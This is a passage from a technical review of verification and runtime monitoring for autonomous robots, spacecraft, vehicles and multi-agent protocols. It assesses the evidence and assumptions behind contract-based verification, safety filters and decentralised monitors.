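However, this property covers the command but not the rover's movement. Navigation guarantees only that it reports arrival correctly, so it satisfies its contract even if the rover is stuck behind a barrel, as long as it does not report arrival. To claim that the rover leaves the radiation, the engineers would need a stronger guarantee from navigation.

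The third rule also requires outputs to remain available once a module has produced them, so that the agent has all its inputs at the same time. As a result, the agent could combine an outdated green status from waypoint 6 with the rover's new position at waypoint 7. Luckcuck and colleagues leave it to the engineers to ensure that the rule's simplifying assumption suits their robot.

Engineers must also check that each formula means what they intended. In English, the agent's last guarantee is that the rover returns to the entrance if the radiation is dangerous or there are no more waypoints. The paper's formula writes the second condition as "there is no waypoint *i* + 1" and applies it to every number *i*, not just to the rover's current waypoint. There is no waypoint 13, so the condition is always true for *i* = 12, and the formula, read literally, requires the agent to command a return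 at all times. The inference rule still applies, because it concerns only how the modules fit together. The monitor specification derived from this guarantee leaves out the second condition, so the monitor does not raise a constant alarm.

Luckcuck and colleagues examined 56 papers on verifying autonomous systems to find out how widely the method applies. They judged the method suitable for the systems in 20 of the papers. Another 20 papers dealt with swarms or other distributed systems with an unspecified number of similar members, which the rules cannot yet handle. Teams of fixed size were borderline, since engineers could treat each robot as a module of a larger system.

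### A different method for each module

The inference rules show what follows if every module fulfils its contract. Luckcuck and colleagues checked separately whether each of the rover's four modules does so, using a different method for each.

The researchers reviewed the code for localisation, since an experiment would have revealed little when the simulated sensors had no noise. For the radiation sensor, they wrote a short model of the program and proved by hand that every range of readings gives the right colour.

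They checked the agent with a model checker, which explores every possible run of a program. Their first version of one property required the agent to carry out an inspection at some time after arriving at a waypoint. An agent that skipped waypoint 4 and inspected waypoint 5 would have satisfied this version, so they added another in which the agent must also come to believe that it has inspected the waypoint.

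For navigation, they sent the simulated rover to random destinations 47 times. It stopped an average of 21.4 centimetres from its goal. They had set a tolerance of 25 centimetres and concluded that the module met its contract. But in the worst run, the rover stopped 43 centimetres away. The contract has to hold for every destination, so one such run is enough to refute it at this tolerance. The paper also gives a standard deviation of 4 millimetres, which is impossible for 47 runs that include this one. The true figure must be above 3 centimetres, so the rover's accuracy varied much more than the paper suggests.

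Contracts make it easier to replace a module. Luckcuck and colleagues wrote a second version of the agent in Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking, and verified it against the same contract. The new version needs its own evidence, but the argument that combines the contracts stays the same.

The evidence for the four modules ranges in strength from a code review to an exhaustive check. The system-level property depends on all of it, so a reviewer needs to know how much confidence the combined evidence deserves. Luckcuck and colleagues leave this question to future work.

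### What the monitors check

Luckcuck and colleagues also give each module a monitor, which they describe as a safety net. Their tool VANDA translates the guarantees into specifications for ROSMonitoring, a runtime verification framework for ROS. Each monitor is an additional module that subscribes to the relevant topics and publishes an error message when it detects a violation. For example, if the agent commands the rover to move on from waypoint 4 before the rover has inspected it, the agent's monitor reports "violated". In 30 runs, the monitors hardly slowed the rover down.

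The monitors can observe only what the modules publish. The agent's belief about which waypoint the rover had reached was internal, so the engineers changed the program to publish it. The monitor therefore compares the agent's commands with the agent's belief about the rover's location. If the agent believes the rover is at waypoint 5 when it is at waypoint 4, the rover can miss waypoint 4 without the monitor detecting a violation.

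VANDA generates monitors for guarantees but not for assumptions. This avoids duplicate checks between modules, since one module's assumption follows from another's guarantee, but it leaves assumptions about the environment unchecked. Suppose an electrical fault turns a radiation reading of 300 into −5. The reading violates the sensor module's assumption, so the module's guarantee no longer applies. The program classifies any reading below 120 as green, the agent moves on to the next waypoint, and every monitor reports "not violated".

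A monitor for the assumption would detect the −5, but not a broken sensor that always reads 0, because 0 is a permitted value. The rover would need a second radiation sensor to detect that fault. Luckcuck and colleagues plan to add assumption monitors, which would also help with diagnosis, because a violated guarantee may currently mean either that the module is faulty or that its input was outside the assumed range.

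### From observed runs to all runs

Luckcuck and colleagues write that if no monitor reports a violation, "then the system-level property holds". At most, this is true of the runs that the monitors observed. For an observed run without violations, the engineers can argue that every guarantee held and, if the assumptions about the environment also held, that the system-level property did too. The inference rules reach a conclusion about all runs, including future ones, but they require contracts that hold for all permitted inputs, which a log without violations does not establish.

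Suppose the rover completes 299 patrols without a violation. As with the mapping rover's 299 position errors, this supports a claim of 99 per cent, which still allows a violation in 1 patrol out of 100.

The evidence is weaker still for guarantees that apply only under certain conditions. For example, the agent guarantees to return to the entrance only when the radiation is dangerous. If the radiation was dangerous in 5 of the 299 patrols, the other 294 did not test this guarantee, although their logs also read "not violated". Five successes in five tests support only a success rate of at least about 55 per cent, at the same 95 per cent confidence level.

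The word "eventually" also means that a monitor that follows the contract exactly can never report a violation, because an agent that has not commanded a return an hour after a red reading may still do so later. The engineers have to replace "eventually" with a deadline and justify the one they choose, since a rover that turns back after an hour may already have suffered radiation damage.

A violation is conclusive if the monitor is correct and the module's assumption held. One wrong command shows that the agent does not fulfil its contract, so the contract can no longer support the system-level property. Engineers can therefore refute a contract by monitoring a single run, but to establish it for all runs they need a proof, an exhaustive check or some other argument about the unobserved runs.

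### Service calls, actions and message order

The rover's monitors also could not receive service calls, because Luckcuck and colleagues used version 1.0 of ROSMonitoring, which receives only messages on topics. If the agent ordered inspections by calling a service, its monitor would not receive the orders.

Ghaffari Saadat, Dennis and colleagues (2024) removed this limit in *ROSMonitoring 2.0*. The monitor sits between the module that calls a service and the module that provides it, and checks each request and reply before passing it on. They tested this on part of a firefighting drone, in which one module classifies the battery charge as healthy, low or critical and calls a service to change the warning lights.

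The test also showed that messages on different topics can arrive out of order. The monitor often received a battery status before the percentage it was based on, and then reported violations that had not occurred. Version 2.0 can restore the order with time stamps. It keeps a queue for each topic or service, waits until every queue contains a message, and then releases the oldest message for checking. With this procedure, every verdict in the test was correct.

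The verdicts were correct but delayed. The drone called the lights service once at the start and not again until its charge fell to 40 per cent. Between those calls, the queue for that service was empty, so the monitor held back all the messages in the other queues. If a violation had occurred early in the flight, the monitor would have reported it only when the battery was more than half empty. If a module crashes, its queue may stay empty, and the monitor then gives no further verdicts. Ghaffari Saadat and colleagues plan to add time limits, but these could put messages out of order again when one is merely late.

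The ROS monitors that Perez and colleagues generate from written requirements send a message for each violation and nothing otherwise. If a monitor crashes, engineers can therefore easily mistake its silence for normal operation, as with the monitor in the warehouse aisle.

The 2024 version could restore message order only in ROS 1, the older generation of the framework. For ROS 2, it added service monitoring but not ordering. *ROSMonitoring in Action* (2026) extends the ROS 2 version to actions. An action consists of two topics and three services, and a monitor must relate these five channels to follow the task as a whole. The new version generates monitoring for all five from one declaration and reconstructs the course of the action.

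ROSMonitoring no longer has its original limit, but Luckcuck and colleagues still use ROSMonitoring 1.0 for their contract method in the August 2026 version of their paper. They list contracts for services and actions as future work.

### A verified safety function beside an unverified controller

The rover's monitors only report violations, but in a real nuclear facility something also has to stop the robot in time. *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (2023) presents a first attempt at a safety case for an autonomous robot on a British nuclear site. It finds that established hazard analysis methods still work, but that a gap remains when the autonomy itself is part of the safety function. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) recommends that a nuclear safety case limit its safety claims to specific parts of the system.

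*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) follows this approach. An ordinary, unverified ROS controller drives an inspection robot between waypoints. A separate safety function monitors for danger and can override the controller. The prototype has a single safety requirement, that the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres.

The safety function works as follows:

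1. A program reads each lidar scan and finds the shortest distance.
2. If this distance is below 5 centimetres, the program gives a small software agent the belief "too close".
3. The agent has one rule, which is to send a stop signal whenever it acquires this belief.
4. An interceptor module, which sits between the controller and the wheels, replaces the controller's speed commands with zero.

Benjumea and colleagues verified the third and fourth steps. They used a model checker to show that whenever the agent believes the robot is too close, it eventually believes the robot has stopped. They also proved in Dafny that a model of the interceptor outputs zero speed after a stop signal and otherwise passes commands on unchanged.

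The agent's property is weaker than the requirement. It uses "eventually" instead of "immediately" because the model checker does not support explicit time limits. The difference matters at such a short range. If the robot drives at 0.5 metres per second and the lidar scans ten times a second, the robot can cover the full 5 centimetres between two scans.

The property also concerns the agent's beliefs rather than the robot's movement. The agent adds the belief "stopped" as soon as it has sent the stop command, whether or not the wheels have stopped. The property may hold trivially. The test environment printed in the paper generates the belief "stopped" at random but never generates "too close", and if the complete environment does the same, the property's condition never arises.

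The proof about the interceptor covers a model rather than the Python program on the robot. In the model, a stop stays in force until a message cancels it. According to the paper's description, however, the robot resumes normal driving when no new stop signals arrive. If the program works this way, a lost signal could set the robot moving again, and the proof would not apply.

### The tests and the missing parts of the argument

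Benjumea and colleagues tested the system in a simulated waste store, where the robot had to visit three inspection points and return. The safety function intervened so often that they adjusted the route planner to keep the robot away from obstacles. Even then, it intervened several more times. In the laboratory, they used a real robot among cones and barrels. They moved some obstacles from their mapped positions before the run and others while the robot was driving. The robot stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the limit.

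These results show that the override works on a physical robot and that the controller sometimes needs it. The paper does not give the number of trials, so readers cannot estimate a failure rate from the results. The results also cover only obstacles that the robot detected.

Benjumea and colleagues state that a complete safety argument needs more than their proofs. The table lists the evidence for each step and what is still missing.

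| Step | Evidence | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| The lidar detects the obstacle | Simulation and laboratory tests | An account of perception errors |
| Software turns the scan into the belief "too close" | The same tests | Verification of this translation |
| The agent orders a stop | Model checking | A time limit |
| The interceptor blocks the controller | Proof about a model, tests | An account of message delays |
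| The wheels stop | Tests | An account of faults in motors and brakes |
| The robot is safe where it stops | None | A definition of safe states, and recovery procedures |

The last step is a problem because stopping is not always safe in a nuclear facility. Radiation may damage a robot that stops beside a strong source, and people may be unable to retrieve the robot. Benjumea and colleagues also give no argument for how the safety of the whole robot follows from the interaction between the controller and the safety function. The operating system is not certified for safety, and British nuclear operators or regulators would have to accept the verification tools.

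The prototype's controller and safety function are also not independent of each other. They share a computer and a lidar, and both use the same two-dimensional scan, which a ROS program derives from the lidar's three-dimensional data. If an overhanging pipe is missing from the scan, both will miss it. Benjumea and colleagues plan to use separate computers and additional sensors in a final version.

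They acknowledge that a simple hardware cut-off could do everything the safety function does now. They chose software because they want later versions to do things a cut-off cannot, such as guiding the robot back to the door. To do this, the safety function would need stored waypoints and a reliable estimate of the robot's position. If the estimate came from the controller's localisation software, the developer would have to verify that software too.

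## Spacecraft whose monitors can override the controller

The safety function on the nuclear inspection robot stops the robot by setting its wheel speed to zero. A spacecraft has no equivalent command, because it keeps drifting when its thrusters are off and could hit another craft. A monitor that protects a spacecraft must therefore determine which command is safe at that moment and have the authority to send it to the thrusters in place of the controller's command.

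Engineers call this arrangement runtime assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) introduces it with an incident from May 2016, when a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness during a tight turn over Arizona and the aircraft went into a dive. An automatic system detected an imminent crash, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

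The main controller in that case was a person, but it could also be a neural network. The monitor uses only the spacecraft's state and the proposed command, so developers can retrain the network without verifying the monitor again. Hobbs and colleagues add that runtime assurance is meant to increase confidence in a system, and that developers still need some confidence in the main controller.

### The safe set

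A system can be within all its limits and still be certain to break one. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit the wall, but no brakes can stop it in time. A safe set is a set of states, all within the limits, that the available controls can keep the system inside forever, so no safe set includes the car's state.

For a craft moving straight towards an obstacle, the safe set follows from the braking distance. If *s* is the distance left and *a* is the deceleration the thrusters can achieve, a speed *v* is safe when

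*v*² ≤ 2*as*.

With *a* = 0.078 metres per second squared and 4 metres left, the highest safe speed is 0.79 metres per second. At 0.9 metres per second the craft would need 5.2 metres to stop. The safe set also depends on the thrusters. With half the thrust, the highest safe speed falls to 0.56 metres per second.

For more complicated motion, engineers often cannot find such a formula. They can instead choose a backup manoeuvre and have the onboard computer simulate it from the current state. If the simulated path stays within the limits and ends in a condition known to be safe, such as a stable orbit around the other craft, the current state is safe too. The computer checks only a finite number of points on the path, so the path could still leave the limits between them.

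### Switching controllers or adjusting commands

The older way to intervene is the Simplex architecture, which has an advanced controller, a simpler safe controller, and a decision module that switches between them. A latched system leaves the safe controller in control until a stated release condition holds, while an unlatched system switches back to the advanced controller as soon as the spacecraft is back in the safe set.

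*SOTER on ROS* (Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues, 2020) applies Simplex to groups of robots. Earlier frameworks used one switch for the whole system, which is hard to design when many programs exchange messages at irregular times. In SOTER, each robot has one switch for its route planner and another for the program that carries out the route. In one of the simulations, two delivery robots have monitors for low battery, leaving the permitted area and collisions. The safe responses are, respectively, to drive to the charger, skip to the next destination and wait for the other robot.

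These responses can conflict, so the developers ranked them by hand, putting collisions first and the battery last. A robot waiting for the other to move could therefore use up the charge it needs to reach the charger. Shivakumar and colleagues left a systematic way of combining the monitors to future work.

A filter avoids switching by adjusting the command. For each constraint, engineers define a margin *h*, which is positive when the craft is inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter then solves this problem many times during a flight:

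choose the command *u* that minimises ‖*u* − *u*(desired)‖², subject to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*) for every constraint.

The first part keeps the command as close as possible to the one the controller proposed. The condition limits how fast each margin may shrink. The function α is zero when *h* is zero and grows with *h*, so the craft can move freely when it is far from a limit but may not go past it.

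Suppose the speed limit is 1 metre per second, the margin *h* is the limit minus the current speed, and α(*h*) is 0.5*h*. At 0.9 metres per second the margin is 0.1, and it may shrink by at most 0.05 per second. If the controller requests an acceleration of 0.03 metres per second squared, the filter passes the request on unchanged, but it reduces a request for 0.08 to 0.05. With several constraints, the filter needs one command that satisfies all the conditions, and such a command may not exist.

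### Five craft around a sixth

In *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, van Wijk and Hobbs (2023) built such a filter for a group of small satellites in low Earth orbit. Several craft, called deputies, inspect a passive craft called the chief. Each 12-kilogram deputy can produce 1 newton of thrust along each axis. The table lists the constraints.

| Constraint | Limit |
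|---|---|
| Distance between a deputy and the chief | At least 10 metres between centres |
| Distance between two deputies | At least 10 metres between centres |
| Speed near the chief | At most 0.2 m/s, plus about 0.002 m/s for each metre of distance |
| Sun in the sensor's view of the chief | Sun at least 30 degrees from the sensor's axis |
| Sun in the view if a deputy turned its sensor to another deputy | The same |
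| Distance from the chief | At most 1,000 metres |
| Coasting without thrust, deputy and chief | No collision within 500 seconds |
| Coasting without thrust, two deputies | No collision within 500 seconds |
| Velocity | At most 1 m/s along each axis |
| Fuel | At most 20 m/s of total velocity change |

For each constraint except the fuel limit, Dunlap and colleagues defined a margin that takes the limited thrust into account. The thrusters can accelerate a deputy at 0.083 metres per second squared. In the worst case, orbital motion opposes the thrust and reduces this to 0.078.

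The filter cannot enforce the fuel limit because it uses fuel to enforce the other constraints. Full thrust along one axis would use up the allowance in four minutes. The researchers therefore added a latched switch for the fuel limit. An onboard prediction shows whether the deputy could still reach a parking orbit, an ellipse around the chief that needs no thrust, within its fuel limit. Before that becomes impossible, a backup controller takes over and steers the deputy there. The deputy then stays clear of the chief, but it may violate other constraints because it no longer manoeuvres. The researchers tested the switch in a simulation with a single deputy.

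### One central filter or one on each craft

The group can use one central filter, which calculates the commands for all the deputies together, or each deputy can have its own filter. Either kind of filter has the positions and velocities of all the craft, but only the central filter also has the commands for all the deputies.

Dunlap and colleagues first ran a 3,000-second simulation with five deputies and a deliberately aggressive controller, which steered all five at the chief and then commanded them to go beyond the 1,000-metre limit. Both arrangements satisfied every constraint.

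The researchers then simulated 2,000 starting situations for 500 seconds each, again with five deputies. They spread the starting positions and velocities evenly over the possible range and replaced any that already violated a constraint. A run counted as a failure if any deputy violated a constraint or if a filter found no command that satisfied every constraint. No runs failed with the central filter. With separate filters, 181 runs (9.05 per cent) failed from the same starting situations.

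All 181 failures involved the constraint that keeps the Sun out of view of a sensor pointed at another deputy. The margin for this constraint assumes that a deputy can use its full acceleration to stay out of the forbidden zone. Suppose deputy B has to accelerate left to keep the Sun out of its line to A, and right to keep it out of its line to C. B cannot do both, but a central filter can move A and C instead. If each deputy has a separate filter, the filters on A and C do not receive B's command, so they rely on acceleration that B cannot provide.

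Dunlap and colleagues suggest changing the function α or relaxing the Sun constraint when necessary. When they removed that constraint and repeated the 2,000 runs, the separate filters had no failures either. This confirms the cause, but the fix drops a requirement. Dropping it may be acceptable, because in the simulation the sensors always point at the chief. The developer could then make a narrower claim, such as that deputies do not turn their sensors toward each other.

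Dunlap, Hamilton and Hobbs (2024) later tested a more gradual version of this remedy in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Scalable Multiagent Spacecraft Inspection*. They trained neural networks to control the deputies, with the networks' commands passing through a filter. If constraints conflict, the filter may violate any of them except the two on collisions, but the penalty is so large that it does so only as a last resort. The trained networks completed the inspection in every test with three craft. The study measured success, reward, fuel, torque and duration, but not how often the filter relaxed a constraint, which is the figure a safety case would need.

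### What the separation rule takes for granted

The rule for the distance between two deputies contains an assumption that is easy to overlook. If *d* is the distance between their centres, the rule allows them to approach each other at a speed of up to

√(4*a*(*d* − 10)).

The braking formula for two deputies has a 4 where the formula for a single craft has a 2. Dunlap and colleagues explain that this is because both deputies can slow down, which doubles the available deceleration.

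Suppose two deputies are 14 metres apart. With *a* = 0.078, the rule allows a closing speed of about 1.1 metres per second, but if only one of them brakes, the highest safe speed is about 0.8 metres per second. At 1.1 metres per second, a single braking craft would need 8 metres to stop the approach and only 4 are available, so the centres would end up 6 metres apart instead of 10. Small satellites would still miss each other at that distance, but the shortfall grows with the starting distance, and from 20 metres, where the rule allows about 1.8 metres per second, the centres would meet.

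Another constraint in the 2023 study covers this case: two deputies may not be on courses that would lead to a collision within 500 seconds of coasting. A head-on approach from 14 metres would break the 10-metre limit in less than 4 seconds, so the filter would prevent it long before the separation rule mattered. If one deputy lost its thrusters, both could coast past each other.

The 2024 study kept the separation rule but applied the coasting constraint only to collisions with the chief, so nothing else in the list backs up the assumption that both deputies brake any longer. A reviewer comparing the two lists could easily miss this, because the separation rule looks the same in both. In a GSN diagram, the developer could attach the assumption "both craft can brake" to the claim about separation, and a monitor for thruster faults could check that assumption in flight.

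### What 2,000 successful simulations support

A filter fits the template for a monitor with a recovery action because it detects when the spacecraft is approaching a limit and responds. The developer needs evidence that the measured positions are accurate, that the margins are correct, that one command can always satisfy all the constraints, and that the computer and thrusters can carry out that command in time. Dunlap and colleagues support the margins with mathematics but rely on the simulations for evidence that the constraints are compatible.

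They write that such simulations let a designer verify safety "for almost any state", but 2,000 runs cannot support that claim. If the runs are a fair sample, 2,000 successes give 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 0.15 per cent of runs would fail. A 30-day month contains 5,184 periods of 500 seconds. If each period resembled one of the runs, a failure rate of 0.15 per cent would mean about 8 failures a month.

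The runs also cover very few of the possible starting states. Five deputies together have 30 position and velocity values. Splitting each value's range in half gives about a billion combinations, and the runs started in at most 2,000 of them. With separate filters, nearly one run in ten led to a conflict, so the researchers found the problem at once. They could easily have missed a conflict that occurs in only one run in 100,000.

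The controller also gave no commands in the 2,000 runs, so the deputies drifted and the filter intervened when necessary. A learned controller could keep pushing the craft towards states that drifting craft rarely reach. The safety case needs the claim that the filter works with any controller, but the only evidence from an active controller is the 3,000-second simulation of each arrangement.

A proof would cover every state in the safe set and every command from the controller, including those nobody simulated. But Hobbs and colleagues point out that guarantees derived from a model no longer hold when the real system deviates significantly from it, so the safety case would also need tests of the real spacecraft.

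Recent work on spacecraft still relies largely on simulation. In *Control Barrier Functions for Safe Free-Flying Robotic Spacecraft Operations*, Meinert, Stadler and colleagues (2026) turn the European Space Agency's guidelines for close approaches into constraints for a craft that grasps a tumbling object. The craft has separate filters for its movement, orientation and robotic arm. Each filter's output becomes a known input to the next, so these filters have information about each other's commands that the deputies' filters lacked. *Safety-Guaranteed Imitation Learning from Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) places a filter behind a neural network that steers a single craft. Both methods were tested in the same detailed simulator.

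### A proof for separate filters

Conflicts between constraints are a general problem for groups with learned controllers. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (2025) notes that they persist even when each agent's motion is very simple. In *Inverse Safety Filtering* (2026), agents infer one another's hidden constraints from their filtered actions, which could help a deputy recognise that its neighbour cannot give way.

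Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, prove that separate filters can work without such guesses. They simulate cars with learned controllers on a roundabout and at an intersection. Each car broadcasts its position, speed and route ten times a second. Its filter predicts what would happen if every car braked to a stop along its route, and permits a command only if all the cars could still make this emergency stop without colliding after the command.

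Cars have an advantage over spacecraft because they are safe once they have all stopped. If the current state is safe, braking satisfies every constraint at once, so the filters always have at least one permitted command. The deputies' filters had no such fallback.

The filters also need a rule for how far each car may depart from the emergency stop. Suppose two cars would stop with 2 metres to spare, and the filters allow this reserve to shrink to 1 metre in the next step. The cars can then divide the other metre between them, for example 0.7 metres for the approaching car and 0.3 for the other. The proof holds for any division that adds up to the full amount.

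The researchers deliberately tested the filters on controllers that drove badly. The table gives some results from 60 simulated minutes with 12 or 16 cars.

| Arrangement | Collisions per km | Runs in which the guarantee failed | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1.39 | 60 of 60 | – |
| Separate filters that look only one step ahead | 0.61 | 60 of 60 | 8.0 ms |
| Separate filters, each covering half of the allowed change | 0 | 4 of 60 | 14.2 ms |
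| Separate filters with the proven division | 0 | 0 of 60 | 12.6 ms |
| One central filter | 0 | 0 of 60 | 80.6 ms |

The half-and-half version had no collisions, but in four runs the cars reached states from which the predicted emergency stop would have violated a limit. Each car had kept clear of the other's predicted braking path, but this does not guarantee enough distance when both cars depart from their predictions. A reviewer who counted only collisions would have rated this version equal to the proven one. The central filter added no safety, and with 20 or more cars it took longer than the tenth of a second available for each step.

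The developer would have to include the proof's conditions in the safety case. All the cars must cooperate, and their messages must arrive reliably and without delay. The proof also covers only the moments when the filters run. At the speed limit of 50 km/h, a car travels 1.4 metres between runs, while the required clearance between cars is 10 centimetres.

As with the deputies, the filter relies on the other vehicle to brake. Xu and colleagues compared filtered controllers with human drivers recorded on the same roundabout. People typically entered ahead of a circulating car if it was at least 3.9 seconds away, while the controllers entered when it was as little as 1.4 seconds away. In one case, the circulating car had to slow from 8.8 to about 3 metres per second. The controllers shortened the median journey by 14 per cent without a collision, but only because every car in the simulation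 responded as the filters required. The researchers left traffic with human drivers, pedestrians and cyclists to future work.

### Learned controllers without their filter

A filter can also change what the controller learns. If the filter corrects every dangerous command during training, the controller is never trained on their consequences and may come to depend on the correction. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin trained robots behind a central filter with a common learning method, then removed the filter, and the robots collided in 98 per cent of test episodes (*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, 2026). A safety case for a filtered system therefore cannot treat the learned controller as a backup if the filter crashes, unless the developer has tested the controller alone.

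Gadipudi and colleagues want to remove the filter because a central one becomes slow in large teams, as the number of pairs that must not collide grows from 10 with five robots to 190 with 20. Their method trains each robot to imitate the filter's corrections, including in artificial situations where a collision is imminent. The resulting controllers use only what each robot senses nearby. They had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes, and controllers trained in teams of three also avoided collisions in teams of up to eight.

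The researchers also derive an upper bound on the probability of a collision. It depends on how closely the controllers imitate the filter and how well the training situations cover those the robots later meet. If the robots encounter some type of situation up to ten times as often as it appeared in training, the bound is ten times as high. The bound applies only to robots that can change their velocity instantly, which a drifting spacecraft cannot do.

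## Groups of agents and violations that no single monitor can see

Each filter on the simulated cars receives the position and route of every neighbour, so it can check a rule that concerns several vehicles. In many groups of robots or software agents, however, a monitor has access only to the messages that one agent sends or receives. These local monitors can together replace a central monitor for some rules but not others.

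### Rules that engineers can divide among local monitors

*Decentralizing MAS Monitoring with DecAMon* (Ferrando, Ancona and Mascardi, 2017) answers this question for agent interaction protocols, which specify the messages that agents may exchange and their order. In one example, software agents represent people writing a conference paper. After Alice submits the paper to the conference system, she informs her supervisor, Dave, and the system sends her an acknowledgement, in either order. Engineers can give each agent its own monitor here. If Alice submits the paper twice, both her monitor and the system's detect the extra message. If she informs Dave before submitting, her monitor detects the wrong order because it receives both messages.

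In another example, Alice and Carol run experiments for the paper. If the results are good by the evening, Alice asks Dave for a meeting. Otherwise, Carol asks a colleague, Bob, for one. The protocol allows only one of these messages. Suppose Alice and Carol both ask for a meeting. Alice's and Dave's monitors each record a permitted message from Alice to Dave, and Carol's and Bob's monitors each record a permitted message from Carol to Bob. All four monitors report "not violated", although the agents have broken the protocol.

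The two protocols differ in which agents take part in related messages. Ferrando and colleagues call two messages *e*₁ and *e*₂ a critical point if the protocol makes them alternatives, or has one directly follow the other, and

involved(*e*₁) ∩ involved(*e*₂) = ∅,

which means that no agent takes part in both. A protocol without critical points needs only one monitor per agent, even if no agent handles every message. For example, if A must write to B, then B to C, then C to D, each message shares an agent with the next. If C writes to D too early, C's monitor detects this because it has not yet recorded the message from B.

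For each critical point, one monitor must cover an agent from each of the two messages. In the meeting example, the engineers can pair Alice or Dave with Carol or Bob, which gives four possible groupings. The other two agents can keep their own monitors. The DecAMon program calculates such groupings automatically. For a protocol with 15 agents, it found 5,632 groupings in about two minutes, while a version that produces one grouping at a time found the first in 9 milliseconds.

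The paper's main theorem is that, with such a grouping, a central monitor detects a violation at a critical point if and only if at least one group monitor does. A developer could use this in a safety case to justify not having a central monitor for a particular protocol.

The result depends on how the engineers model a message. In these examples, sending and receiving form a single event that involves two agents. On a real network they are separate events, each involving one agent. If they are modelled separately and Alice must write to Bob and then to Carol, DecAMon places all three under the same monitor, because Bob's monitor alone cannot establish that Alice sent the message Bob received. Ferrando and colleagues allow looser groupings if the network is reliable or nobody can forge messages. The developer would have to state these assumptions in the safety case.

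### Monitors that exchange data

Engineers can monitor several agents with local monitors that exchange data, instead of one central monitor. Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues (2025), in *Centralized vs. Decentralized Monitors for Hyperproperties*, study properties that compare the event sequences of several agents. Their method takes a formula for such a property and generates either a central monitor or a set of communicating local monitors. They prove that both versions detect every violation and raise no false alarms.

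The local version covers fewer properties. For example, a property might require that whenever one agent raises an alarm, at least one other agent raises it in the same step. The central monitor can check this, but the method for local monitors does not cover it, because the formula requires a new search for a second agent at every step. The model also assumes that all agents advance together, one step at a time.

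Monitors on separate machines run at different speeds, and some may crash. Bonakdarpour, Fraigniaud and colleagues, in *Challenges in Fault-tolerant Distributed Runtime Verification*, consider monitors that never wait for one another, so one crash cannot block the rest. Such monitors cannot always agree on a picture of the system.

Their example is a system in which every request needs an acknowledgement and every acknowledgement must belong to a request. Suppose monitor 1 records a request and monitor 2 records the acknowledgement. If monitor 1 finishes before monitor 2 shares its data, monitor 1 has a request without an acknowledgement, although the system is in a correct state. Monitors can therefore reach different verdicts even when they all work properly.

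Bonakdarpour and colleagues also report a lower bound on the number of different verdicts the monitors need if no combination of verdicts can occur in both a correct run and an incorrect one. Even with only one possible request and one possible acknowledgement, the monitors need three verdicts, and more complex properties require more.

### What a missing message does to a verdict

The theorem about groupings assumes that each monitor receives every message of the agents it covers. In *Mind the Gap!*, Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi drop this assumption and study gaps, points where a monitor detects that an agent sent a message but not what the message was.

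When a message is missing, the monitor lists every message that the protocol allows at that point and continues with all the possibilities, each with a probability. Other monitors can help narrow them down. For example, in a warehouse protocol, monitor 1 may calculate that the missing message was "load" or "wait", and monitor 2 that it was "wait" or "charge". If monitor 1 next receives a message that the protocol allows only after "wait", it rules out "load" and informs monitor 2, which rules out "charge".

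This method can hide a violation because it considers only messages that the protocol allows. Ancona and colleagues give the example of a protocol that permits only message *a*, repeated forever. If the missing message was a forbidden *b*, the monitors still fill the gap with *a*, and they never detect the violation if all later messages are *a*. The probabilities don't help because they come from the same protocol. The method also assumes that every gap stands for exactly one message and that all monitors detect it at the same time. It cannot account for a message that disappears without leaving a detectable gap.

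A monitor can sometimes infer an unobserved event from its effects. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, defines verdicts by comparing the observations with a model of the system. The verdict is "true" if the property holds in every run that fits the observations, "false" if it fails in every such run, and "unknown" otherwise.

Suppose a robot's gripper can fail without any message reporting the failure. If the robot switches to a slow mode one second after a failure, and at no other time, a monitor can infer the failure from the change of speed. If nothing observable changes, no monitor can detect it. In an intermediate case, the robot always slows down after a failure but may take any length of time to do so. The monitor will eventually detect the failure, but the developer cannot use the monitor as a safeguard because the delay has no upper limit.

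Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, gives an exact condition for when partial data are enough. Let obs(*τ*) be the part of a history *τ* that reaches the monitor, and *b*(*τ*) the correct answer for that history. The monitor can always give the correct answer if and only if

obs(*τ*) = obs(*τ′*) ⇒ *b*(*τ*) = *b*(*τ′*)

for all histories that can occur. In other words, two histories that look the same to the monitor must never need different answers.

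His running example is a software agent that repairs computer incidents and needs approval before each repair. If the software that passes events to the monitor removes the incident number, the monitor cannot distinguish an approval for one incident from an approval for another. Filtering can also cause timing errors. If an approval must be among the last six events but the software leaves out routine diagnostic events, the six events the monitor receives cover a longer period, and it may accept an approval that is too old. A better algorithm in the monitor cannot correct either error, because the monitor never receives the necessary information.

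### Properties that no finite record can settle

Even a monitor that receives every event has only a finite record of a run that may continue indefinitely, so a verdict of "not violated" applies only to the events so far. *Towards Partial Monitoring* (2021) points out that for a safety property, which requires that something bad never happens, a monitor can report a violation or an inconclusive result, but never that the property is permanently satisfied.

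By contrast, the monitor can confirm a property such as "the rover eventually returns to the entrance" when the rover arrives, but it can never report a violation, as with the contracts for modular robots.

For some properties, neither answer is ever possible. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, explain this with the property that every request eventually receives an acknowledgement, written as

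□(*r* ⇒ ◇*a*).

The square means "always", and the diamond again means "eventually". Suppose the monitor has recorded 1,000 requests and 1,000 acknowledgements. The property is false if the agents send only requests from now on, and true if they send only acknowledgements. Both futures are possible after any finite record, so the verdict stays "unknown" forever.

| Property | Can a finite record prove a violation? | Can it prove that the property holds? |
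|---|---|---|
| Two robots never collide | Yes | No |
| The rover eventually returns to the entrance | No | Yes |
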